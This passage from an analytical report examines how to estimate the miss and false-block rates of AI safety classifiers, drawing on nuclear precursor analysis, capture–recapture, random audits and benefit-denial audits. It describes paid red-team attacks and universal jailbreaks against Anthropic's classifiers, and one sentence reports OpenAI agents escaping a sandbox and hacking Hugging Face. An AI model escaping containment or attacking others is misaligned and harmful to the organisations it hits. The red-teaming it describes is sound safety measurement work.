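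Companies do most of the tracing, so they can affect the share of misses that get confirmed. An operator that stopped investigating complaints would confirm fewer misses, and its ceiling on recall would rise. A fall in confirmed reports, like a fall in overturned decisions, therefore doesn't by itself show that the restrictions have improved.

### Estimating the total from two lists

An operator needs a second way of finding harms to work out what share of them it hears about. Capture–recapture is a method for estimating the total from the two sets of results. Biologists use it to count animals they can't see all at once. They might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If they later catch 80 fish and 25 of them are marked, they have caught a quarter of the marked fish. They assume they have also caught a quarter of all the fish, which puts the total at about 320.

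For two lists of misses, let n₁ be the number on the first list, n₂ the number on the second and m the number on both. Then:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The formula works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a miss's chance of being on the other. But misses that are easy to find tend to be on both.

Suppose the operator of the invented programme makes its first list from the six misses it traced from outside reports. Its staff make the second list by searching the logs for suspicious activity, and find 18 misses. They find half of the misses that caused visible harm, because the users responsible tended to behave conspicuously, but only a tenth of the others.

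| | Visible harm | No visible harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Traced from reports | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Found by staff | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| On both lists | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The estimated total is 6 × 18 / 3, or 36, about a third of the true number. The staff found three of the six reported misses, which implies that they found half of all misses, but they found only 18%. If they had been equally good at finding every kind of miss, they would probably have found about one of the six, and the estimate would have been 108. The two lists are therefore statistically dependent, even though the staff never saw the outside reports.

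The estimate is also very unstable. It would be 54 if the two lists shared two misses instead of three, and 27 if they shared four.

Agarwal and colleagues considered using capture–recapture to count wrong removals by comparing an audit with successful appeals. They rejected the method because an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an audit and to be appealed, which makes the estimate, in their words, "unstable to the point of uselessness".

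Information sharing makes the problem worse. Anthropic passes intelligence about attackers to authorities and other companies. This is good for security, but it makes an operation on Anthropic's list more likely to end up on theirs. A Microsoft report from July 2026 and Anthropic's September report both describe a way of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. Such overlaps between the two companies' lists might reflect cooperation as much as thorough searching.

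Dependence can also make the estimated total too high. If staff close an account as soon as they notice suspicious activity, they may prevent the harm that would have led to an outside report. Fewer misses then appear on both lists, which raises the estimate. If no miss appears on both, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them. They still have to make an assumption about the misses that are on no list, which they can't confirm from the lists.

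An operator with good reason to think that easy cases dominate both lists can treat the estimate as a rough minimum. In the example, that minimum would be 36 misses, six times the number the operator had traced from reports. It could be sure only that there were at least 21, the number of different misses on the two lists.

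## Near-misses: learning from failures that did no damage

A near-miss is an event in which some safeguards failed and harm could have followed but didn't. Near-misses matter most where the feared harm has never happened. If no AI model has ever helped anybody start a pandemic, there are no such incidents to count, but there may have been many occasions when one safeguard failed and another, or luck, prevented the harm.

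Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio without damaging the core. A year and a half later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. In 1978, a review group had urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse such early warnings, which engineers call precursors. The NRC set up a programme to do so after the accident.

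### From an event to a probability

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Plants have to report certain events, such as the failure of a safety system, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For each remaining report, an analyst uses a computer model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage that plant's core. The analyst marks the safeguards that failed as failed and leaves the others at their usual chance of failing. The model then gives the chance that the event would have led to core damage, known as the conditional core damage probability. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) interprets this number as an estimate of the plant's remaining defence.

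Suppose a plant loses its outside power. It has two emergency generators, each with a 2% chance of failing, and a last-resort way of cooling the core that has a 5% chance of failing. Core damage requires all three to fail, so the chance is normally 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.00002. If one generator does fail, the analyst sets its chance of failing to 1, and the result rises to 0.001. The analyst still uses 2% for the second generator, even if it started, because it might not start next time.

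Other faults come to light in a routine test, without any emergency. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If F is the yearly frequency of core damage with the fault, F₀ is the normal frequency and T is the fault's duration in years, then:

increase = (1 − e^(−F × T)) − (1 − e^(−F₀ × T)), or about (F − F₀) × T

A fault that raises the frequency from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 per year and lasts three months adds about 0.00002.

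An event counts as a precursor if its result is at least one in a million, though for events that shut down the reactor, the threshold is higher at some plants. The NRC calls a precursor important if its result is one in 10,000 or higher and significant if it is one in 1,000 or higher, and it reports significant ones to Congress. A second analyst checks every result, and the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on each precursor.

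In 2024, plants filed 165 reports, of which 24 passed the screening and nine proved to be precursors; an inspection revealed one more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The last significant precursor, with a result of 0.006, was in 2002, when several safety systems at Davis-Besse turned out to be faulty at the same time.

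### Adding up the near-misses

To estimate how often core damage happens, an analyst adds up the results and divides by the years of operation:

rate = sum of conditional probabilities / reactor-years

Suppose a group of reactors runs for 200 reactor-years and has three precursors, with conditional probabilities of an accident of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. These add up to 0.013, and dividing by 200 gives 0.000065 accidents per reactor-year, or about one in 15,400 reactor-years. If the analyst knew only that there had been no accident, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/200, or 0.015 per reactor-year, about 230 times higher. The near-misses therefore add a lot of information, provided the conditional probabilities are right.

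The NRC's list allows a rough check. It contains 41 significant precursors from 1969 to 1979, and their conditional probabilities add up to about 1.0. One core damage accident happened in those years, at Three Mile Island. It isn't on the list because the harm did happen. The match is encouraging, but with one accident expected, there was still a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. Two events make up 70% of the sum. One was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. Its conditional probability was 0.4.

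Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used such sums to track American reactors over time and found that the rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below one in 10,000 reactor-years. This roughly matches the predictions of the plants' risk models, but the agreement is partly circular because the conditional probabilities come from the same kind of model.

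### Why the sum can be wrong

Adding up near-miss scores can count the same danger twice. Suppose core damage requires two safeguards to fail in the same year, and each fails independently in one year out of 100. Over 10,000 years, both should fail together once. But each safeguard will fail about 100 times, and each failure scores 0.01, the chance that the other fails too. The scores add up to two accidents, twice the true number.

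The simple sum tends to be too high. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares it with three other estimators on data from 1990 to 1993. The study can discuss the bias only in theory, because nobody knows the true rate of core damage.

Double counting can also happen within a single analysis. The NRC's models already include the average chance that a generator is down for maintenance, so an analyst who also marks the generator as unavailable must remove that average. Similarly, Wheatley and colleagues point out that giving the actual accident at Three Mile Island a probability of 1 overcounts it, since the valve might have closed.

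Other errors make the sum too low. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the NRC's models missed 30% of the non-negligible precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. An analyst can't calculate a sensible probability for an accident that the model doesn't contain.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) add in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the calculations can't account for the link between what starts an accident and whether the protections work. In the generator example, a storm that cuts the power might also flood the generator room. If that raised the second generator's chance of failing from 2% to 50%, the conditional probability would rise from 0.001 to 0.025.

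*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) concludes that risk models underestimate the frequency of nuclear accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. That figure includes older and very different plants, so it doesn't refute the lower American estimate, but it is a reason to treat the precursor sum as a rough guide.

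Trends are more reliable than absolute rates only if the method stays the same, and the NRC has changed its method. Until 1992 it used simpler calculations, which may have overstated the danger of some events. In the 1970s and 1980s it typically screened out failures that left a backup working, so it probably counted too few precursors.

### Aviation's voluntary reports

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report near-misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds. The FAA offers limited immunity to encourage people to report.

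These accounts are good for finding hazards. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives the example of an engine failing during take-off. A modern jet should survive this if the pilot reacts quickly and correctly. Studying the flights on which pilots did so could improve training and prevent a later crash.

But the reports can't show how often a hazard occurs, because people choose whether to report. If accounts of pilots turning onto the wrong runway rise from 50 a year to 100, the mistake may have become twice as common, or pilots may have become twice as likely to report it. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it isn't. It also predicts that reporting will change as airlines monitor more flight data, since many monitoring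 schemes reward crews for sending a written account to the airline.

NASA also tested whether a survey could measure how often safety problems happen. The National Academies found so many deficiencies in the survey that they advised against using its public data for rates or trends. So asking people about near-misses, instead of waiting for reports, doesn't guarantee a usable rate.

### The idea of a fixed ratio

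In 1931, the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. If this ratio held everywhere, a safety manager could predict major injuries by counting near-misses, and halving the near-misses would halve the major injuries.

The nuclear figures are hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio. The table adds up the conditional probabilities in the NRC's list of significant precursors to give the number of accidents expected under its models.

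| | 1969–1979 | 1980–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant precursors | 41 | 16 |
| Expected accidents | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Precursors per expected accident | 41 | about 260 |

The ratio changed more than sixfold within one industry and under one definition of a near-miss. Some of the change may be due to simpler calculations before 1992, but near-misses also differ greatly. The Browns Ferry fire came 400 times closer to core damage than the 1977 stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which scored 0.001.

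Reducing the number of near-misses may therefore do little to prevent accidents. Preventing half of the 72 lesser precursors from 2015 to 2024 would have cut the number of precursors by 49% but the total risk by only about 17%, whereas preventing the two important ones would have cut the number by 3% and the risk by about 65%. Likewise, an AI company could halve the number of harmless jailbreaks without preventing the most dangerous one.

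### Near-misses for AI restrictions

A useful definition of a near-miss should tell staff exactly which events to record. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that nuclear and aviation regulators do this by listing clear criteria, which cover some malfunctions that hurt nobody. For an AI restriction, the criteria could be that the rule covered the activity, the restriction let it through, and no harm followed. If a classifier misses a request for help with a weapon, the miss would then count as a near-miss when the model itself refuses, or when the user gets an answer but never acts on it.

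An event can be an incident for one type of harm and a near-miss for a worse one. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face when they broke out of their sandbox and hacked the company in July 2026, but the attack was at most a near-miss for mass casualties caused by AI agents.

Analysts would also need a baseline, as they do for nuclear faults. For example, the jailbreak that led to the export controls of June 2026 got past Fable 5's safeguards, but if weaker models could give the same help, as Anthropic's tests suggest, the jailbreak's score would be close to zero.

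Recent proposals mostly concern collecting reports of near-misses, not scoring them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses government systems for reporting harms and near-misses after a product's release, and notes that some allow anonymous or confidential reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers near-misses as part of AI incident reporting but finds that formal duties to report remain uneven across jurisdictions.

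Schemes for reporting near-misses are rare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The report rated the two together, so the share with a working system for near-misses could be lower. It defines an AI incident as requiring consequences such as injury or property loss, so a country that collected only such incidents would record no near-misses.

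### Who could supply the probabilities

Someone would still have to estimate how close each near-miss came to causing harm. *The fair reward problem* (2019) notes that nuclear analysts can do this because they have mature, detailed models of each plant, and that most other sectors lack comparable models. AI companies have no equivalent model of how a request the restrictions missed leads to harm.

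AI companies could partly estimate how likely a near-miss was to cause harm. Suppose a classifier misses a request for help with a weapon. The model refuses 90% of such requests, account monitoring stops 80% of the users who get an answer, and 1% of the remaining users could use the answer to cause harm. The conditional probability of harm, given the classifier's miss, is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.0002. The company could estimate the first two numbers by paying people to attack its safeguards.

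Even those numbers would be unreliable, because the failures are linked. An attacker skilled enough to fool the classifier is probably better than average at fooling the model. If the model refused only half of the requests that got past the classifier, the result would be five times higher. Wortman and colleagues raise the same problem about reactors, but it may be worse for AI because attackers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards, unlike a storm that disables a reactor's generators.

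The 1% is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the attacker's skills, materials and intentions. Weapons experts could offer a judgment, but they would have few cases to check it against. Precise-looking scores would be misleading. Wheatley and colleagues suggest using simplified models to estimate nuclear precursors to the nearest power of ten, and similarly coarse estimates would suit AI. An analyst could then say that one near-miss was probably 100 times more serious than another without claiming to know the probability of either.

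Who does the scoring also matters. Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster* contrasts central programmes such as the NRC's with those that individual companies or sites run. An AI company has the logs and knows its safeguards best, but it would benefit from giving its own near-misses low scores. The NRC's arrangement, in which outside analysts calculate the score and the company comments on it, seems better. The analysts would need access to confidential logs, and companies might report less if a high score could lead to penalties. Immunity like that in aviation would encourage reporting, but it would also make carelessness harder to punish.

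In the invented programme, 80 of the 100 misses do no visible harm, and the operator receives reports of 24 of those 80. Adding these 24 to the six traced incidents gives 30 confirmed misses. This lowers the ceiling on recall from 99.94% to 99.7% (10,890 / 10,920), still far above the true 90%.

The nuclear method would also give the wrong answer. One miss in five causes visible harm, so each confirmed miss, including the six incidents, would score 0.2. The 30 confirmed misses would then imply six harms, when there were 20. The scores are right, but the total is too low because the operator hears of only 30% of its misses. American nuclear plants are legally required to report, so their total is more complete.

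As in aviation, the operator would learn more from the content of the reports than from their number. If 15 of the 24 described the same jailbreak, the operator could train its classifier to block that technique without knowing how many other misses there were.

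## Random audits and test cases with known answers

Operators learn of appeals, incidents and near-misses because somebody reports them or looks for them. In a random audit, the operator instead draws some blocked requests and some allowed ones at random, and reviewers judge each one again. The sample should then resemble the requests it was drawn from, whether or not anybody complained, and the operator can calculate how far off it is likely to be.

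### Judging a random sample again

The reviewers should not know what the classifier decided. A reviewer who knows the classifier blocked a request may look for reasons to agree, so the operator should mix blocked and allowed requests. As with appeals, reviewers must use the original evidence and rule.

Suppose the operator of the invented programme draws 1,000 of its 10,890 blocks. If w is the share of sampled blocks that are wrong and n is the sample size, the 95% margin of error is:

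margin = 1.96 × √(w × (1 − w) / n)

Reviewers would find that about 917 of the 1,000 audited blocks were wrong, or 91.7%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. Successful appeals proved only that at least 2.8% of the blocks were wrong. The audit implies a total of between 9,800 and 10,180 wrong blocks. Nearly all of the million requests were harmless, so the false positive rate is between 0.98% and 1.02%.

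The same method fails for misses. A sample of 1,000 passes has a 90% chance of containing none of the 100 misses. If it contains none, the upper bound from the rule of three is almost 3,000 misses among all the passes, so recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

To estimate a rare share p to within a fifth of its value, an auditor needs to review about 96 × (1 − p) / p cases. Wei and colleagues calculate that this means about 96,000 reviews if there is one miss in 1,000 passes. The invented programme would need 950,000 reviews, or about 485,000 after correcting for the sample's large share of the total. That is still about half of the traffic, more than any company is likely to have people read.

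Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter far more when misses are rare. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless requests harmful, they will report about 10 misses in a sample of 1,000 passed requests that probably contains none. The operator would then estimate nearly 10,000 misses in total and put recall at about 9% instead of 90%. A second person could remove most of these errors by checking the ten or so apparent misses.

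### Searching where misses are likely

An auditor can find more misses by concentrating on the riskiest passes. In stratified sampling, a separate classifier gives every pass a risk score, the auditor sorts the passes into groups by score, and reviewers read a random sample from each group. If N is the number of passes, N₁ the number in the first group and p₁ the share of misses in that group's sample, and so on for the other groups, then:

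estimated share of misses = (N₁/N) × p₁ + (N₂/N) × p₂ + …

Suppose a risk score picks out a group of 10,000 passes that contains 80 of the invented programme's 100 misses. Reviewers who read a random 1,000 of those passes will find about eight misses. Each represents ten in the group, so the estimate for the group is 80, give or take about 50.

The other 979,110 passes still contain 20 misses, and a further sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of finding none of them. The operator would then estimate 80 misses in all and a false negative rate of about 8%, close to the true 10%. But in one audit out of 50, reviewers would find a miss in the large group. That miss would count as about 979 misses, raising the estimated total to more than 1,000. The method is correct on average, but a single audit will probably estimate slightly too few misses and may occasionally estimate ten times too many.

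Wei and colleagues point out that a poor risk score makes the audit less efficient but can't bias the estimate, because people make the final judgment. For an AI company, though, the loss of efficiency could be severe. If the score came from a classifier similar to the one that let the requests through, a new jailbreak would probably get past both, and the resulting misses would end up in the large low-scoring group, where reviewers would rarely find them.

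Wei and colleagues recommend dividing the cases into groups of equal size and reviewing a small pilot sample from each. The auditor then reviews more cases from the groups whose pilot results varied most. In their simulation on comments from news sites, the best version of this method needed about half as many reviews as simple random sampling.

They also tried stratified sampling on December 2022 comments from six Reddit communities. A classifier sorted each community's visible comments into eight groups by how likely they were to be personal attacks, and annotators read 50 from each group.

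| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

The last column gives maximums because Wei and colleagues lacked complete records of the removed comments and so assumed that all of them were personal attacks. This assumption matters most for r/legaladvice, where moderators remove many comments for being off topic. If only one in ten of the comments removed there was an attack, recall would be about 34%.

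The study's margins of error also look too small. The 1.5% estimate for r/legaladvice comes from 400 comments, which means annotators found six attacks. A simple random sample with that result would give a range of roughly 0.6% to 3.2%, but the study reports 1.25% to 1.75%. By the study's own calculation, an estimate accurate to within a fifth would require about 5,000 reviews. The finding for r/politics is more reliable, since annotators found 28 attacks there and moderators removed fewer than one comment in 100.

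### When reviewers check some cases more than others

Many operators will already have reviewed cases, most of them blocks. Recall calculated from these cases will be too high because they leave out most of the misses. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises, for example, when doctors biopsy patients who test positive but seldom biopsy the rest.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. A screening test flags 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. Doctors check all 170 people with positive results, but only 83 of the 830 with negative results, and find two of those 83 ill. The test catches 80 of the 82 ill people among those checked, or 98%, but its true recall is 80% because it catches only 80 of all 100 ill people.

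Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. In terms of AI restrictions, let B be the number of blocks and P the number of passes. Let h₁ be the harmful share of the blocks that reviewers checked, and h₂ the harmful share of the passes they checked. Then:

recall = (h₁ × B) / (h₁ × B + h₂ × P)

In Alonzo's example, this is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. The correction can be large with real data. In a study of a heart scan on 487 emergency patients, doctors checked the diagnosis for 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. Recall was 74% before the correction and 24% after it.

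Precision needs no such correction if a request's chance of being checked depends only on whether the classifier blocked it. The corrected recall relies on the same condition, which AI companies will often break. If the operator of the invented programme checked 50 passes because of complaints and found six harmful, the formula would count 12% of all passes, nearly 119,000, as misses and put recall below 1%. But those 50 passes don't represent the rest, because the complaints led reviewers to the harmful cases.

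An analyst who doubts the assumption can calculate the full range of values the data allow. For the heart scan, the patients doctors never checked could all have been ill or all healthy, so recall could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. That range is too wide to be much use, but it shows how much the 24% figure depends on the assumption.

The correction is also unstable when reviewers find only a few misses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagined 500 patients, 40 of whom had a biopsy despite a normal scan. The corrected recall is 77% if two of the 40 have cancer, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which a single missed cancer would have lowered to 70%.

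The recall estimate for the invented programme is even more sensitive to a single miss. The formula gives a recall of 100% if reviewers find no misses in 1,000 random passes, but about 48% if they find one. An operator should therefore publish any recall figure together with the number of misses its reviewers found.

### How often American states wrongly deny unemployment benefits

The United States has used random audits to measure both kinds of error in unemployment insurance for more than 20 years. Paying an ineligible person is equivalent to a false negative, and denying an eligible person is equivalent to a false positive. Every state draws random samples of its payments and denials each week. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, most states check 480 payments a year, and the ten with the smallest workloads check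 360. Each state also checks 150 denials in each of three categories: past earnings, the reason for leaving the job, and continuing conditions such as looking for work.

Investigators in these audits know why the agency denied the claim and examine only that issue, so the audits aren't blind. They also collect new evidence from claimants, employers and others, so the audits measure whether the denial was right on the true facts, not whether it was reasonable on the evidence the agency had.

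The table shows national results for the year to June 2023 from the U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*. The last column leaves out mistakes that the agency or an appeal had already corrected.

| Issue | Denials | Wrong | Wrong and not yet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past earnings | 1.43 million | 11.3% (± 0.8) | 9.6% |
| Reason for leaving the job | 1.41 million | 11.1% (± 0.7) | 9.4% |
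| Continuing conditions | 3.30 million | 12.9% (± 0.7) | 10.8% |

Together, these rates imply that about 743,000 of the 6.1 million denials, or 12%, were wrong. Agencies and appeals had corrected only about 119,000 of them. Those corrections alone would show only that at least 1.9% of denials were wrong, less than a sixth of the rate estimated from the audits. This is good evidence from a real programme that corrections can reveal only a small share of errors.

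The error rate also differs greatly between states. For denials over continuing conditions, it was 36% in California and 2% in Arkansas, a gap far larger than California's margin of error of nine percentage points.

What counts as an error matters just as much. O'Rourke (2025) reports in *Workers Denied* that 97% of California's denials over past earnings contained some error, but only 26% were improper. In most of the faulty cases, the agency had skipped a required check of the person's more recent earnings, but the person would have failed that check anyway.

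The audits have weaknesses. In about half of the denied cases, investigators never interviewed the claimant and relied on records, employers and other people. The count of wrong denials includes some people who were ineligible for benefits for a different reason, since investigators look only at the issue behind the denial.

For payments, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* gives an overpayment rate of 12.65% for the year to June 2025. This is a share of dollars, so one large overpayment can count as much as many small ones. Nobody can calculate the false negative rate, the share of ineligible claims that agencies paid, from these figures because the payment samples consist of weeks of benefit and the denial samples consist of decisions. An AI company could avoid this problem by sampling individual requests from both those it allowed and those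 it refused.

A few hundred cases per state are enough because mistakes are common. In the hypothetical programme, samples of that size would be large enough to estimate the error rate among blocks but not among passes.

### A random review that made no difference

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides veterans' appeals about their benefits. From 2003 to 2016, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and to reduce remands, in which a higher court sends a case back for another decision.

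The Board chose the drafts at random, so the programme was also an experiment. If the reviews removed important errors, veterans should have appealed less often against reviewed decisions, and the court should have sent fewer of them back. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. David Ames, one of the four co-authors, had been chief of the office that carried out the reviews, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute.

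Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the failure was probably by design. The Board judged its own performance by an "accuracy" measure, and scoring well on it conflicted with correcting errors. Presumably, the more errors the reviewers recorded, the worse the Board looked. The federal audit office, GAO, reported in 2023 that the Board still checked random drafts each month for types of error it defined itself, but had not fully assessed what caused the common ones.

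An AI company could test its own audits in the same way. It would review a random sample of blocks, lift those found to be wrong, and then compare the success rate of appeals against the remaining blocks in the sample with the rate for blocks that nobody reviewed. In the invented programme, 63% of appeals normally succeed. If the audit had found every wrong block, only about 10% of appeals against the remaining ones would succeed, because reviewers grant one unjustified appeal in ten. If the rate stayed near 63%, the audit would be missing most of the mistakes.

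### Harmless questions as test cases

Testers can avoid judging cases again by planting cases whose right answer they already know. Exam questions are a convenient source of harmless requests. Soon after Claude Fable 5 launched, the testing company Vals AI gave it the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had flagged, but 56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

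The classifiers must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions, because the fallback answers added 37.6 percentage points to the score. They can't have flagged more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.6% correctly itself. Nearly all of these flags were false positives by the harm standard, since an exam question with a known answer is unlikely to help anybody build a weapon. But many were correct under the rule as written, because Anthropic had decided to block almost all biology at launch.

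Other tests of the same model gave very different figures. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, and 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.1% to 74.9%. The safeguards were the same in every test, so the refusal rate depends mostly on the questions the tester picks. None of these results measures the false positive rate for real traffic, in which graduate-level science is presumably rare.

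Planted questions are more useful for tracking changes. If a company runs the same questions before and after it updates a classifier, any change in refusals comes from the update. But a company that knows the questions can train its classifier to let those through, so testers should keep some secret. Keeping them secret can be difficult. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' prompts for 30 days, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of the model rather than expose its private questions.

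### Paying experts to attack the safeguards

To measure misses, testers use harmful requests as the planted cases and try hard to get them past the safeguards. Anthropic did this with an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with weapons of mass destruction. It gave outside experts ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

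In February 2025, Anthropic opened a less restrictive version to the public for a week and challenged participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Experts attacked Anthropic's 2026 version for more than 1,700 hours, and nobody got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

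The results depend heavily on the definition of success. At least 339 people in the public test got past at least one question, obtaining an answer that the classifiers should have blocked. That is at least 339 misses by the definition used for ordinary requests, although the headline result is one universal jailbreak. The rate of universal jailbreaks also depends on whose time is counted. Anthropic counted only people who had got past at least one question, which gives one per 3,700 hours. Counting all 13,960 people who tried the test gives one per more than 10,000 hours.

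The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally respond to a new technique within days. But real attackers may have more time and a stronger motive than a cash prize.

Anthropic also ran 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The model answered 86% of the attacks without the classifiers and 4.4% with the classifiers. The 4.4% applies only to the attacks in Anthropic's test set. The false negative rate for real traffic depends on how common each kind of attack is. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of clumsy harmful requests and 40% of expert ones. It misses about 3% overall if experts make 5% of the harmful requests, and about 11% if they make 25%.

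A test set could measure the classifier's real miss rate only if it matched the harmful requests people actually send, including those the classifier misses. Building one would require a representative sample of the misses, which the operator lacks. Expert attacks are still worth paying for because they show whether a determined person can get past the classifier and how much effort it takes. For a danger such as chemical weapons, where one success could cause serious harm, that may matter more than the average miss rate.

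### Who should do the auditing

A company's own reviewers know its rules and can read its logs, but they may share its misreadings of the rules. They may also have reason to find few errors, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals shows. In the unemployment audits, state staff investigate their own agency's decisions, but the federal government publishes the results and supplies the software and random numbers used to select the cases. States therefore can't pick easy cases or hide bad results, though a lenient investigator could still understate the errors.

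In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to employees'. The company compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

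OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An audit of blocked requests would therefore have to be within that scope.

Such evaluators could make a random audit much more credible. They could draw the sample themselves, hide the classifier's decisions from the reviewers, and plant cases with known answers to measure how often the reviewers are wrong. To limit how many outsiders see private conversations, the company's staff could still do most of the reading, and the evaluators could re-judge a small random share of the cases.

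Redacting the text of a request for help with a weapon does little harm, because readers don't need it to understand an error rate. But they can't interpret the rate without the sample size, the number of misses found and the rule that reviewers applied. Evaluators should get a company's agreement to publish those three things before the audit starts, when neither side knows the result. Delays in publication matter too, because companies replace their models so quickly that a report published three months late would probably describe safeguards that had already changed.

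## Estimating what restricted cases would have done

Under the harm standard, whether a block was right depends on what the blocked person would have done with the answer. A random audit can't show this, though it can show whether a second reviewer agrees with the block. Researchers have worked on this problem mainly in courts, hospitals and benefit offices, where a decision can also prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise.

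### The selective labels problem

A court can learn whether a defendant would turn up for trial only if the judge releases the defendant beforehand. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to describe data in which outcomes, or labels, exist only for the cases that somebody let through. The released defendants aren't a random sample, because the judge chose them.

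A model fitted to the released cases will therefore tend to give inaccurate predictions for the rest. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge talks to them, releases the 60 who seem reliable and detains the other 40. Six of the 60 (10%) fail to appear. Of the 40 detained, 16 (40%) would have failed to appear if released. A model fitted only to the files and the known outcomes will predict a 10% failure rate for all such defendants, which implies that 90% of the detentions were unnecessary, when the true figure is 60%.

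The model goes wrong here because the judge saw something that isn't in the files. This matters less for an automated classifier, since the operator has all the information the classifier used. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes another problem that classifiers do have. Statisticians usually correct for uneven release rates by weighting. If judges release one in five defendants of a certain type, each released defendant counts as five. This can't work for a type that judges never release, such as murder suspects who are ineligible for bail. A classifier with a fixed threshold is an extreme case, because it blocks every request that scores above the threshold.

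De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating experts' decisions as correct wherever the experts almost always agree. They tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child-abuse hotline, whose staff decide which calls to investigate. With partly simulated outcomes, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on calls that staff would confidently dismiss, but this showed only when the test included those calls. Their approach may help a company build a better classifier, but it can't help measure how often restrictions are wrong, because it assumes that the most consistent restrictions are right.

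### The widest honest range

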